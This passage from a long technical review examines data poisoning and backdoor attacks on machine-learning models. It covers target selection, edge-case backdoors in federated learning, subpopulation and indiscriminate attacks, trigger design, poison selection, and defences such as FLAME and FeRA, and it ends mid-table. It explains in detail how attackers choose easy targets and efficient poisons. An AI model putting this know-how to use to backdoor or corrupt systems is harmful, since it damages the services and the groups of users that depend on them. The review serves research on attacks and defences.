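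Xu and colleagues now report that both EPA and DPS are much less predictive on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, although an early test with four high-EPA and four low-EPA images from a single class had looked promising. They suspect that more varied classes make predictions less stable during clean training. They also used only eight clean runs on this dataset instead of 100, which makes each score less reliable. The paper lists this failure among its limitations, but it matters more than that suggests because most real image collections are more varied than CIFAR-10.

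### Fixed targets and chosen targets

Xu and colleagues' argument for reporting the hardest targets is strongest when researchers are comparing attacks. A new method can't improve on the 528 pairs where gradient matching always succeeded, so including those pairs makes two methods look more alike than they are.

Measuring the threat is a different job, because it depends on who picks the target. Xu and colleagues give results for three photographs of cars, each attacked 72 times (eight models for each of nine wrong classes):

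| Photograph | EPA | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| First car | 0.999 | 22% |
| Second car | 0.678 | 90% |
| Third car | 0.028 | 99% |

An attacker might need to get the first photograph past a website that rejects photographs of cars, and be unable to use a different one. The average success rate over the three cars, 70%, would badly overstate his chances. The success rate on the hardest targets would be close to the right figure.

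Even an attacker with a fixed target has some choice, because he doesn't care which wrong class the filter assigns. The 22% is 16 successes out of 72. If all 16 fell in two classes, he could aim at one of those and succeed every time, but if they were spread evenly, choosing a class would hardly help. An average over wrong classes can therefore understate the threat he poses, and he should be judged on the easiest class that serves his purpose.

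An attacker who can't choose the target may still have an easy one. Another attacker may have to target the second photograph and have a 90% chance of success. A defender who doesn't know which photograph an attacker will need should want results for a random sample, including how success varies within it. Results on the hardest targets show how much of the threat remains when the attacker is unlucky.

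Now suppose a car dealer owns all three photographs and needs to get any one of them onto the site. The third isn't evidence of a poisoning threat, because clean models almost always misclassify it and the dealer can probably upload it without poisoning anything. If the site's developers fix that error, he can try the second photograph. His chance of success is then about 90%, so neither the 22% nor the 70% is a good estimate of the risk the defender faces.

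The dealer is more likely to have an easy target if he can choose from more photographs. If he has 20 that resemble a random sample of the test set, the chance that at least one falls among the lowest 5% by EPA is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. He can use one set of clean training runs to score all 20, so he doesn't have to attack each one. Xu and colleagues accept that their measures could help attackers in this way. They consider the added risk small, since an attacker could already find easy targets by running many attacks, and they expect defenders to benefit more.

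This is a reason not to report only the hardest targets. For an attacker who can choose any target, the relevant cases are the easiest images that the clean model gets right, and Xu and colleagues' proposed evaluation would leave these out.

### What a sound report would contain

A reader who wants to judge an attack against a particular threat needs more than one average. A sound report would give:

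- **The choice of targets.** Separate success rates for a random sample, for the hardest targets and for the easiest ones, with the last two groups limited to images that clean models classify correctly.
- **Results for each target and wrong class.** An average of 50% could mean that every attack has an even chance, or that half the targets always fall and the other half never do.
- **A clean baseline.** How often models trained without poisons already give the target the attacker's class, measured on finished models that otherwise train in the same way.
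- **The number of different targets.** Eight retrained models for one airplane say little about other airplanes. Even for the wrong class that was easiest for airplanes, success averaged 74% with a standard deviation of 35 points between images, so 100 airplanes give a margin of error of about 7 points either way.
- **Several budgets.** The results for dogs at 1% would have hidden a 40-point gap that appeared at 0.1%.
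- **The attacker's access.** What the attacker knows about the victim's network and data, and whether the poisons replace clean images or are extra ones.

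## What happens when the target is a rare kind of input?

An attacker may want a model to misclassify a whole category of rare images, such as photographs of one airline's planes, rather than a single photograph. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) calls this an edge-case backdoor. The images are unlikely to appear in the training or test data, but a person can easily classify them and a clean model would normally get them right. The attacker teaches the model a wrong label for them. He doesn't have to alter the test image, as he would if the trigger were a patch.

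Wang and colleagues call a set of examples "$p$-edge-case" if $P(x) \le p$ for every input $x$ in the set, where $P(x)$ is how densely the data cluster around $x$ and $p$ is small. They exclude inputs with a density of zero, which are easier to detect. They estimate density in much the same way as Yuksekgonul and colleagues do for their atypicality score. The definition is therefore based on distance from other images, although Wang and colleagues chose the examples in their paper as rare kinds of input.

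The poison images are photographs with wrong labels, so the attacker must control the labels, unlike in a clean-label attack. Wang and colleagues chose federated learning, which gives the attacker that control.

### Training on other people's devices

In federated learning, many devices train one shared model without handing over their data. Google's Gboard keyboard uses it to predict the next word, and Apple's Siri uses it for speech recognition, as Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues note in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021).

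1. A central server picks a small random set $S$ of devices, called clients, and sends them the current weights $w$.
2. Each client $i$ trains the model on its own $n_i$ examples and sends back new weights $w_i$.
3. The server averages the changes, giving more weight to clients with more data:

$$w_{\text{next}} = w + \sum_{i \in S} \frac{n_i}{n_S}\,(w_i - w), \qquad n_S = \sum_{i \in S} n_i .$$

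The server never sees the images or their labels, so nobody notices if a client labels a plane "truck".

An attacker can use a client in two ways. In data poisoning, he changes the images and labels on the device and lets the normal software train on them. In model poisoning, he breaks into the device and sends back any weights he chooses. For example, he can multiply his change to the weights by $n_S/n_i$. If the shared model has almost finished training, the honest changes are close to zero, and the average ends up near the attacker's model. Wang and colleagues tested both attacks, but only their results for the first are evidence about data poisoning.

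### Airliners labelled "truck"

Wang and colleagues ran three experiments with images and two with text. They simulated all the clients.

| Training data | Clients (chosen per round) | Rare images | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 200 (10) | Southwest Airlines planes | "truck" |
| EMNIST, handwritten digits | 3,383 (30) | 7s from Swedish church records | "1" |
| ImageNet | 1,000 (10) | People in traditional Cretan costume | A random class |

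The CIFAR-10 experiment used 245 downloaded photographs of Southwest planes, with 196 given to the attacker and 49 kept for testing. Rotating each photograph produced four versions. The attacker never trained on the test planes, so a successful attack means that the model learned the wrong label for Southwest planes as a category. The shared model had already been trained to about 78% accuracy before the attack began.

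The attacker also needs ordinary, correctly labelled images. Wang and colleagues found that their attacks worked well when more than half of the attacker's data came from the rare category, but were weak when too little of it did.

In the tests against defences, an attacker took part in one round out of ten. With ten clients per round, that is 1% of all updates. In other tests, an attacker took part as often as every round or as rarely as one round in a hundred, or the server chose clients at random from a population in which 0.5% to 5% were attackers. In a population of 200, 0.5% is a single client, and the server picks it about once every 20 rounds. With fewer attackers, the model learned the wrong label more slowly, but Wang and colleagues report that it still did so if training went on long enough.

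Wang and colleagues also tested whether rarity matters by giving some of the rare images, correctly labelled, to honest clients. The attack weakened as honest clients held more of them, although it was still fairly strong when they held half. This comparison is flawed because every image given to an honest client was taken from the attacker. In the most extreme case, the attacker had only 10% of the images, which would weaken any attack. One of the text experiments seems to avoid this problem. The researchers added correct sentences to honest clients' data and apparently left the attacker's sentences alone, and the attack still weakened. Rarity therefore probably helps the attacker, because honest clients who have no Southwest planes can't correct the wrong label.

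### Why the accuracy test looks normal

If a category makes up a share $q$ of the test set and the attack lowers accuracy on that category by $d$, overall accuracy falls by only $q \times d$. CIFAR-10 contains no Southwest planes, so $q$ is zero and the standard test can't detect errors on them.

Suppose instead that one test image in 10,000 belongs to the category and the model misclassifies every such image. Accuracy then falls by 0.01 percentage points. For a model with 90% accuracy, the sampling error on a test set of 10,000 images is about 0.3 points, thirty times as large. A random test set of this size also has a 37% chance of containing no image from the category.

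The attack must also leave other predictions alone. Wang and colleagues prove that this is possible under certain conditions. Let $x$ be the activations, the numbers that reach one layer of the network, for an ordinary image, and let $x_e$ be those for a rare image. The attacker wants to change the layer's weights by a matrix $\Delta$ such that

$$\Delta x = 0 \ \text{ for every ordinary image}, \qquad \Delta x_e = s_e \ \text{ for every rare image},$$

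where $s_e$ is the shift that makes the network misclassify the rare image. Such a matrix exists if no image's activations are a weighted sum of the others'. Koh and Liang's attack worked for a similar reason, by moving the weights in directions that few training images constrain.

The proof takes $s_e$ from an adversarial example, so a network that misclassifies an image after a small pixel edit can also learn to misclassify the unedited image after a small change in its weights. But the proof requires a layer with at least as many units as there are images, and the last hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network had 512 units for 50,000 training images. The theorem helps explain why the attack can work, but it doesn't guarantee success on a network like this one.

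### Defences against edge-case backdoors

A defence in federated learning usually works on the updates, because the server can't inspect the data. Wang and colleagues tried five:

- clipping updates that are too large;
- Krum, which keeps only the update closest to the others;
- Multi-Krum, which keeps several such updates;
- replacing the average with a kind of median;
- adding random noise to the shared model.

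On CIFAR-10, data poisoning succeeded against clipping and the median, though both slowed it down. It failed against Krum and Multi-Krum because training on mislabelled planes moved the attacker's weights unusually far. Noise reduced the attack's success but also lowered ordinary accuracy. Model poisoning succeeded against all five defences when the attacker kept his weights close enough to those of the shared model.

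Krum succeeded, but it also excluded honest clients whose data could have corrected the model. When Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients correctly labeled images of Southwest planes, Krum accepted none of their updates.

More recent defences do better. In *Defending the Edge*, Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025) tested several on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them malicious. The attack lasted 100 rounds, and the server picked ten clients per round, so on average one attacker took part in each.

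| Defence | Attack success on rare images | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 88.1% |
| Multi-Krum | 84.3% | 75.9% |
| FLAME | 13.8% | 84.6% |
| FLTrust | 9.7% | 86.2% |
| FeRA | 0.9% | 87.6% |

Accuracy was 88.7% without an attack or a defence. The edge-case backdoor lowered it by only 0.6 points while succeeding on nine out of ten rare images.

FLAME groups similar updates and drops the small groups. FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from a small trusted dataset. In FeRA, Obioma and colleagues' own method, the server runs 64 images through every client's model and looks for clients whose features vary suspiciously less or far more than the others'. It then cuts those clients' influence to a tenth. When the clients' data differed, the attack's success rate stayed between 0.6% and 4.8%.

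FeRA's inventors ran these tests themselves, and the method needs access to each client's model. Some systems use secure aggregation, which protects privacy by showing the server only the combined update. Neither FeRA nor Krum could work there without additions such as protected hardware. The Multi-Krum result also looks much worse than in Wang and colleagues' data poisoning test, probably because Obioma and colleagues' attackers controlled the whole training process on their devices and could shape their updates.

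### How many devices could an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google, argue that most research on poisoning federated learning assumes far too many attackers. Some attacks need 25% of the clients, which would be 250 million phones for Gboard, with its roughly one billion installations. Based on surveys and conversations with experts, they consider up to 0.1% of clients realistic for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device. For Gboard, even 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at their estimate of $25 each, plus the pay of engineers to keep the attack working.

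Indiscriminate data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 85.1%, even without a defence. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that federated learning is highly robust in practice. That conclusion is slightly too strong for model poisoning, which lowered accuracy on a handwriting dataset from 83.4% to 73.4% with only 0.01% of clients and no defence. Simple defences such as clipping prevented most of the damage.

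But Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only indiscriminate attacks, which have to overcome the honest clients' training on ordinary images that nearly every client has. An edge-case attacker faces much less opposition if few honest clients have the rare images. In Wang and colleagues' least frequent attack, one attacker took part in every hundred rounds of ten clients, so malicious updates also made up 0.1% of the total. They report that infrequent attacks eventually succeed, which is some evidence that an edge-case backdoor could work with a realistic number of attackers. But they used a simulation with a small network, and a real service might retrain or replace its model before the attack worked.

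In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticise the assumption that attackers can take part whenever they like. If the server picks ten of 100 clients at random and an attack needs at least four malicious clients in a round, they calculate that the attacker must control 71 clients to have a 99% chance of getting them. If an attack needs one particular client in five rounds in a row, the chance is one in 100,000. Edge-case backdoors can avoid this problem because the attacker's clients don't need to take part together or in consecutive rounds.

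When Chen and colleagues repeated published attacks under more practical conditions, success depended more on the dataset and varied more over time. Several attacks that had looked strong stopped working or visibly lowered ordinary accuracy. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found similar problems in research on backdoors in federated learning. Differences between experiments, programming errors and unrealistic assumptions make results hard to compare, and both attacks and defences can fail under practical conditions.

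These criticisms don't mean that companies have good defences. Chen and colleagues listed nine industrial platforms for federated learning, and seven offered no explicit protection against poisoning. If attacks on these systems are rare, the main reason may be the cost of controlling enough devices.

### Attacks on a group already in the data

A subpopulation attack lowers a model's accuracy on a group of similar inputs, such as portraits of women with grey hair, without changing its accuracy on other inputs. The attacker has to choose the group but doesn't need any of the test images in advance.

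In theory, such attacks should work on any group, however small. If a model gives every member of a group the same answer, and that answer is the group's most common label in the training data, an attacker who flips more than half of the group's labels controls the answer for all of them. Real models only partly behave like this, because they may memorise a wrong label for one photograph without applying it to others.

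In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) ran 1,626 poisoning experiments to find out which groups are most vulnerable. They used portraits of celebrities, internet comments and a table of personal data, with groups defined by features such as age, hair colour or the subject of a comment. In each experiment, they flipped some of the labels in one group and retrained the model. The ratio $\alpha$ of poisoned to clean examples in the group determined how many labels they flipped, so at $\alpha = 2$, two-thirds of the group's labels are wrong.

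They measured the damage as the clean model's accuracy on the group minus the poisoned model's. The table gives the average damage in percentage points at $\alpha = 2$ for the smallest and largest models. "Small" means fewer than 500 portraits or 200 comments, and "large" means more than 10,000 portraits or 5,000 comments.

| Group size | Portraits, ResNet-18 | Portraits, ResNet-101 | Comments, BERT Tiny | Comments, DistilBERT |
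|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 | 12 | 1 | 8 |
| Medium | 19 | 20 | 27 | 58 |
| Large | 62 | 63 | 84 | 83 |

The smallest groups were the hardest to harm. Gupta and colleagues conclude that attacking small groups of this kind appears infeasible, because the model doesn't extend the wrong labels to the whole group. This fits poorly with the paper's summary, which stresses the danger to under-represented groups.

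Larger groups also received far more poison, because the attack flipped a fixed share of each group's labels. Two-thirds is about 150 labels in the smallest group of portraits, which has 226 images, and about 40,000 in the largest, which has 60,026. So the table shows that flipping even most of a small group's labels often does little, but not that large groups are easier to harm with the same number of poisons. Gupta and colleagues also mention a 2023 study of linear classifiers on the table of personal data, which found no link between a group's size and its vulnerability.

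The attack damaged bigger models more on average. At $\alpha = 2$, it did 89% more damage to the largest model than to the smallest for the table of personal data, 45% more for comments and 22% more for portraits. Among the comments, model size mattered most for medium-sized groups. On one such group, 314 inoffensive comments that mentioned Buddhists, the attack lowered accuracy by 2 points for BERT Tiny and 82 for the larger BERT Medium. For portraits, the smallest and largest models differed by at most 6 points within each size class, and each class had only a few groups. Wang and colleagues also found that wider networks learned an edge-case backdoor more easily than narrower ones, though the narrower ones did worse on ordinary inputs. A bigger model can fit an exception without changing its answers elsewhere, which may explain both results.

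Two differences may explain why Southwest planes were easy to attack even though small groups are hard to poison. The first is that the honest clients had no Southwest planes, while a third of each poisoned group in *Fragile Giants* kept its correct labels. The second is how easily a model can tell the group apart. A group that made up 3% of the training data lost up to 80 points of accuracy in the table of personal data, where features such as ethnicity and education are part of the input. The losses were about 35 points for comments and 25 for portraits, where a model has to work out the features for itself. Gupta and colleagues suspect that this explains the gap. If so, a rare group is most vulnerable when its members look alike, differ from everyone else and are missing from the clean data.

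### Does rarity make the harm unimportant?

An error that affects one input in 10,000 can still matter, because an input that is rare in a dataset can be common for one person. Someone who learned to write an old-fashioned 7 will use it on every form, and a poisoned model may read it as a 1 every time.

Suppose a service has a billion users and its model fails once in every 10,000 attempts. If the errors are spread evenly, each user will hardly notice them. If they all fall on the same group, 100,000 people can't use the service at all. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the harm because it is the same in both cases. Wang and colleagues similarly worry that errors from edge-case backdoors will fall on small groups, such as people in particular ethnic dress or people whose handwriting is unusual in the United States, where much of the data may come from. They don't expect these errors to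 be frequent or to affect many users.

Rare road scenes matter for a different reason. A driver who meets a certain scene once in 100,000 kilometres may go years without seeing it. A fleet of self-driving cars that covers ten million kilometres a day would meet it about 100 times a day, and one serious error might kill someone.

Rarity is a drawback for the attacker, though, because a rare input is of little use to him unless it appears when he needs it. If he wants one particular car to brake at a particular moment, a model that misreads ostriches doesn't help much, since he would have to put an ostrich in front of the car himself.

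How much the rarity of the input matters depends on what the attacker wants. A forger can write an old-fashioned 7 on a cheque whenever he likes, and a person who wants to fool a camera can put on a costume. Someone who wants to harm a group doesn't have to do anything after training, because its members will supply the inputs themselves. But they are likely to notice that the model keeps getting their inputs wrong, and their complaints may expose the attack. An attacker who wants to avoid this needs an input that he can produce at will and that nobody else will produce by accident.

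## How do attacks on typical inputs differ?

An ordinary photograph with a small patch in one corner is a typical input. A backdoor attacker doesn't need rare images because he can add the patch whenever he wants an error, and hardly anyone else will add it by accident. An indiscriminate attack also changes predictions on typical images, but it is far harder to carry out because the clean training data counteract it, while they barely weaken a backdoor.

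### Why lowering accuracy is expensive

To lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 by ten percentage points, an attacker has to turn about 1,000 of the 10,000 test predictions from right to wrong. There are probably too few borderline images for that, so the attacker has to push the decision boundary into regions where clean images lie close together.

The clean training images in those regions counteract the poisons. A clean airplane that the model classifies with 99% confidence has a pull, $1-p$, of only 0.01. If the poisons move the boundary so far that this confidence drops to 30%, the pull rises to 0.70, and the same happens to the clean airplanes around it. The attacker needs enough poisons to keep the boundary there despite their combined pull. A targeted attacker has to overcome this pull around only one image, which has few clean neighbours if it is isolated.

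The dog and fish task allows a rough comparison. Koh and Liang could change almost any single prediction by altering ten training photographs. Suya, Zhang and colleagues attacked a linear classifier on the same task in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), adding 54 poisons, a budget of 3%. The error rate rose by 7.9 percentage points, but the classifier still classified more than 90% of the test photographs correctly.

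Suya and colleagues ran several of the strongest known attacks on seven datasets. The attacks mostly did about equally well on any one dataset, but the damage varied greatly between datasets.

| Task | Error before | Increase at a 3% budget | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 | 0.05 |
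| Enron emails (spam or not) | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The last two columns describe the data along the direction $w$ in which the clean classifier separates the classes:

$$\text{separation} = \big|\bar s_+ - \bar s_-\big|, \qquad \text{reach} = \max_{x \in C} w^\top x - \min_{x \in C} w^\top x .$$

Here $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average scores $w^\top x$ of the two classes, and $C$ is the set of poisons the attacker may use. The spread is the standard deviation of the scores within a class. When the classes are far apart compared with their spread, a small shift of the boundary changes few predictions. The reach limits how far out a poison can lie, and therefore how much it can move the boundary. The reach is roughly a hundred times the distance between the classes for the Enron emails and about four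 times for the digits.

Suya and colleagues also removed the most ambiguous Enron emails, the 3% closest to the decision boundary (last row of the table). This cut the clean error to 0.2%, but the attack then did slightly more damage, so ambiguous emails were not what made this dataset vulnerable.

Better features can make a task harder to poison. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from six networks of different quality. Features from the better networks separated the classes more widely, and the attack did less damage to classifiers trained on them. The correlation between the damage and each of the two ratios was -0.98. They acknowledge that this correlation, across only six networks, does not prove a cause.

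### Accuracy losses in neural networks

Early indiscriminate attacks barely affected neural networks. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) added as many mislabelled digits as there were clean ones, and two networks lost only 0.1 and 0.07 percentage points of accuracy. Their own attack does more damage by training a second network to turn clean images into poisons while the victim's model keeps adapting to them.

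In 2023, Lu and colleagues introduced a stronger attack called gradient cancelling. The attacker first finds weights that perform badly, usually by corrupting a trained model directly. The attacker then adjusts the poisons' pixels, but not their labels, so that their gradients come as close as possible to cancelling those of the clean images at the bad weights. Lu and colleagues derived $\tau$ from this balance. But the victim starts training from random weights and may not reach the bad ones, so Lu and colleagues measured the damage after retraining.

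The table gives the accuracy lost in percentage points. At a budget of 100%, there is one poison for every clean image.

| Victim | Attack | 3% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2022 attack | 5.5 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Gradient cancelling | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 2022 attack | 1.1 | 1.3 | 4.8 |
| Convolutional network, digits | Gradient cancelling | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 |
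| Logistic regression, digits | 2022 attack | 2.8 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| Logistic regression, digits | Gradient cancelling | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 |

Most of the damage to the ResNet-18 comes from the first 3% of poisons. Adding more can't make gradient cancelling much more effective, because its target weights reduce accuracy by only 21.7 points. An attacker could choose more damaging target weights, but reaching them would take more poisons.

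These figures probably overstate what an attacker could do with real image files. The strongest poisons contain pixel values outside the range of the clean data. When Lu and colleagues clipped the values to that range, the loss at a 3% budget fell from about 23 points to 11 for logistic regression on digits, and from 9.6 to 5.9 for the convolutional network. The attacker also knew the network's design and the clean training data, which Lu and colleagues admit may not be realistic.

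A developer who expects 95% accuracy will notice if the model reaches only 81%. But a developer training on a new dataset may not know what accuracy to expect, and could blame a loss of a few points on the difficulty of the task.

### Outliers that damage ordinary predictions

An indiscriminate attack mostly affects typical inputs, but its poisons are often atypical. According to *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018), an attacker who can give the poisons any feature values will mostly produce outliers, because a point far from the rest moves the decision boundary more. In one example, a single added point visibly shifts the boundary, and it works best at the edge of the permitted range. Such points are also easier for a defender to filter out.

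An attacker can also relabel outliers already in the data. *Outlier-Oriented Poisoning Attack* (Paracha, Arshad and colleagues, 2024) changes the labels of the training examples furthest from the decision boundaries. These are outliers in an unusual sense, because they are the easiest examples to classify. After relabeling, the model's confidence in the wrong label, $p$, is close to zero, so the examples' pull, $1-p$, is close to its maximum.

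The attack was tried on a small dataset of iris flowers, among others. The journal version, *Outlier-oriented poisoning attack* (2025), reports that poisoning 15% of the training examples lowered accuracy by 56.07% for naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, but by only 12.28% for a decision tree. Relabelling 15% of the flowers at random would also lower accuracy, so these figures don't show how much the choice of outliers contributed. The attack did less damage on datasets with more classes.

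### A feature that clean data leave unused

A backdoor avoids the resistance of clean images by using a feature that they don't have. Suppose a linear classifier tells dogs from fish, with positive scores for dogs, and the clean weights are $w$. Let $\eta$ be a direction of length 1 in which neither the clean images nor $w$ has any component. The attacker adds $\eta$ to some fish images and labels them "dog". Training can fit them by changing the weights to $w + c\,\eta$, which gives these scores:

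$$\text{clean image: } (w + c\,\eta)^\top x = w^\top x, \qquad \text{image with trigger: } (w + c\,\eta)^\top (x + \eta) = w^\top x + c .$$

The scores of clean images stay the same, so accuracy on them does too. The score of every image with the trigger rises by $c$. In logistic regression the score is the log-odds of "dog", so a fish that the model classifies with 99% confidence has a score of about -4.6. If $c$ is 5, adding the trigger makes the model classify this fish as a dog, along with every fish it classified less confidently. If $c$ is large enough, the trigger works on both typical and peculiar fish.

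In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) prove more general versions of this result. They define a model family's *memorization capacity* as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs to which it can give arbitrary labels without changing its answers on real data. A backdoor that meets their criteria for success exists if and only if the capacity for inputs with a permitted trigger is at least one. A linear classifier can have zero capacity if its data fill every direction. If it has many more features than the data use, its capacity is large, and even a random direction will probably work as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know the data.

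The proofs assume that training finds a classifier with no errors on the training set, poisons included. Real photographs also leave no direction completely empty. Still, even a simple model can lose very little ordinary accuracy when poisoned. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) describes a test on handwritten digits in which 10% of the digits other than 0 were given a trigger in the bottom right corner and relabelled "0". The poisoned classifier got 87.75% of the test digits right, compared with 88.24% for the clean one.

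### Hard images as carriers

A backdoor can affect ordinary images, but the choice of training images that carry the trigger also matters, especially in a clean-label attack. Suppose an attacker puts a patch on a typical airplane and keeps the label "airplane". If the model already classifies the image with 99% confidence, it learns almost nothing from the patch. If its confidence is only 50%, the image has fifty times as much effect on the weights, and part of that effect goes towards learning the patch. A truck with the patch and the label "airplane" has an even larger effect, which explains why backdoors that change labels need fewer poisoned images.

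Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues (2025), in *Wicked Oddities*, studied an attacker who supplies the images of a single class and knows nothing about the other classes or the victim's model. Such an attacker can't measure the model's confidence, so he looks for images unlike the others in his class. A public pretrained network turns each image into features $z$, and the image's score is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours in the class:

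$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left( 1 - \frac{z^\top z_i}{\|z\|\,\|z_i\|} \right).$$

The attacker then adds the trigger to the images with the highest scores. Nguyen and colleagues used $k = 50$ and compared this selection with a random one, poisoning 5% of the attacker's class in both cases. On CIFAR-10 that is 250 images, or 0.5% of the training set. The table shows how the attack success rate changed when they replaced random images with hard ones, chosen with a network trained on ImageNet.

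| Trigger | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, VGG19 | Traffic signs, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 31% to 90% | 63% to 83% | 6% to 7% |
| Faint overlay | 29% to 48% | 17% to 23% | 36% to 43% |
| Wave pattern | 50% to 82% | 22% to 48% | 48% to 52% |

Choosing unusual images helped in every case, but the gain ranged from 1 to 59 percentage points. The gains on traffic signs were small, perhaps because the pretrained network had been trained on very different pictures. Photographs of one kind of sign may also look so alike that few of them are unusual.

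The choice of images can matter even more when the attacker has very few poisons. Nguyen and colleagues also tested Narcissus, an attack with an optimised trigger, using just 25 poisons on CIFAR-10. It succeeded 13% of the time with easy images, 56% with random ones and 90% with hard ones.

Attacks don't strictly need hard images, though, because poisoning more images can make up for much of the disadvantage of using ordinary ones. With the patch on 20% of the class instead of 5%, random images reached 78% on ResNet-18, compared with 99% for hard ones.

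Nguyen and colleagues select images that are far from their class, but their explanation concerns images that are hard to learn. They compared their distance score with a standard measure of how far a model's predictions are from the correct labels during training. The correlation was 0.50, so distance is a usable but imprecise substitute for difficulty when the attacker can't train a model on the full dataset.

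### Images that the network keeps forgetting

When the attacker can change labels, careful selection brings smaller gains. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2022) counted how often a network "forgot" each poison, meaning that it gave the image the attacker's label at one point in training and a different label at the next. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, about 66% of the poisons were never forgotten. Removing 40% of all the poisons, starting with these, barely weakened the attack.

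Their selection method works as follows:

1. Add the trigger to a random set of images and give them the attacker's label.
2. Train a network on the poisoned data and count how often it forgets each poison.
3. Keep the half that it forgets most often, and replace the rest with new random images.
4. Repeat the training and replacement ten times.

With one poison per hundred clean images, the selected poisons succeeded 92.1% of the time, compared with 87.6% when the whole set was replaced in every round, which amounts to random choice. Across the CIFAR-10 tests, selection raised the success rate by about 2 to 5 percentage points with the same number of poisons. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class part of ImageNet, it matched random selection with 47% to 75% as many poisons. The comparison favored random selection, which got the best of 30 attempts, while the new method got the best of three. Selection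 also helped against victim models with other network designs and training settings, by 1 to 6 points on CIFAR-10.

A poison that the network often forgets did not necessarily start as an atypical photograph, because Xia and colleagues counted forgetting after adding the trigger and the wrong label. A clear picture of a truck might be hard to learn as an "airplane" because it is a typical truck. A follow-up, *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023), also concludes that easily forgotten poisons play a central role. But these findings concern poisons that are hard to learn, so they aren't evidence about ambiguous or rare photographs.

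### Image-text and generative models

Backdoors also work on newer models that connect images with text, such as CLIP, which learns from captioned images and can classify a picture by finding the description that best matches it. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) attacks CIFAR-10 using concepts such as "engine" or "headlight", with "airplane" as the attacker's class. With the concept "airplane" and only 0.1% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 100% of the time, and accuracy on clean images was 97.4%. With 1% poisoned, clean accuracy was 97.8%.

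The attack succeeded almost 100% of the time, even with concepts other than "airplane", which sounds like an easy case because it leads to the label "airplane". But the poisons were part of a ten-class dataset, so the result is not evidence that an attacker could do the same by poisoning 0.1% of the captioned images such a model first learns from. For a collection of 400 million images, that would mean 400,000 poisons.

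Text-to-image generators also learn from captioned pictures. Nightshade, which Shan and colleagues described in 2023, attacks one word at a time, so that a model prompted for a dog might draw a cat. The attack affects typical requests because "dog" is a common word, but the poisoned images compete only with other pictures of dogs. If a collection of a billion images includes a million of dogs, 1,000 poisoned images make up one in a million of the whole collection but one in a thousand of the dog pictures.

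### The number of poisons or their share?

For indiscriminate attacks, the share of poisons matters more. The condition for gradient cancelling contains only the ratio of poisons to clean images, so doubling the clean data doubles the number of poisons the attacker needs. Even a constant share may not be enough. Lu and colleagues ran two older attacks on handwritten 1s and 7s with a 3% budget, and both became less effective as the training set grew.

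Manoj and Blum's result points the other way for backdoors. The number of poisons that guarantees success is of the order of

$$\frac{V + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon},$$

where $V$ measures the flexibility of the model family, $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and $\epsilon$ is the share of triggered images on which the attack may fail. The size of the clean training set doesn't appear, so the poisons can be a vanishingly small share of the data. But the guarantee is very cautious. For a linear classifier with 2,048 features and a success rate of 90%, it asks for something like 20,000 poisons, while Nguyen and colleagues reached 90% on a far more complex model with 250.

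The share matters again if training penalises large weights, as it usually does. In the dog and fish example, let $m$ of the $N$ training images be poisons, and let the penalty be $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$. If the other weights stay fixed, the weight on the trigger settles where the poisons' pull equals the penalty's:

$$c = \frac{m}{N} \cdot \frac{1-p}{\lambda},$$

where $p$ is the final confidence in the poisons' label. Take $\lambda = 0.0001$ and poisons made from fish that the clean model classifies with 99% confidence. If 0.1% of the images are poisons, $c$ comes to about 4.7, just enough to turn these fish into dogs. If the same poisons sit in a training set ten times as large, $c$ is only about 1 and the attack fails. Clean images put up no resistance to the trigger, but the penalty does.

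No simple rule determines how many poisons a targeted attack needs. The convex polytope attack became much less successful when the number of poisons and the size of the training set grew in proportion, so neither keeping the same share of poisons nor using more of them was enough. The choice of target can matter more than the share or number of poisons, and Xu and colleagues call the difficulty "largely intrinsic to the target".

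### The attacks side by side

The budgets in the table below come from experiments with different models and goals, so they indicate the scale of each attack but can't be used to rank the attacks. The table also includes edge-case backdoors.

| Attack | Inputs affected | Example of budget and effect | Knowledge or access needed | Visible in test accuracy | Dependence on atypical images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
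| Indiscriminate | Test inputs in general | 3%: ResNet-18 loses 5.5 to 13.7 points on CIFAR-10 | Network design and clean training data | Yes, if the developer knows what to expect | Low for the inputs, but the poisons are often outliers |
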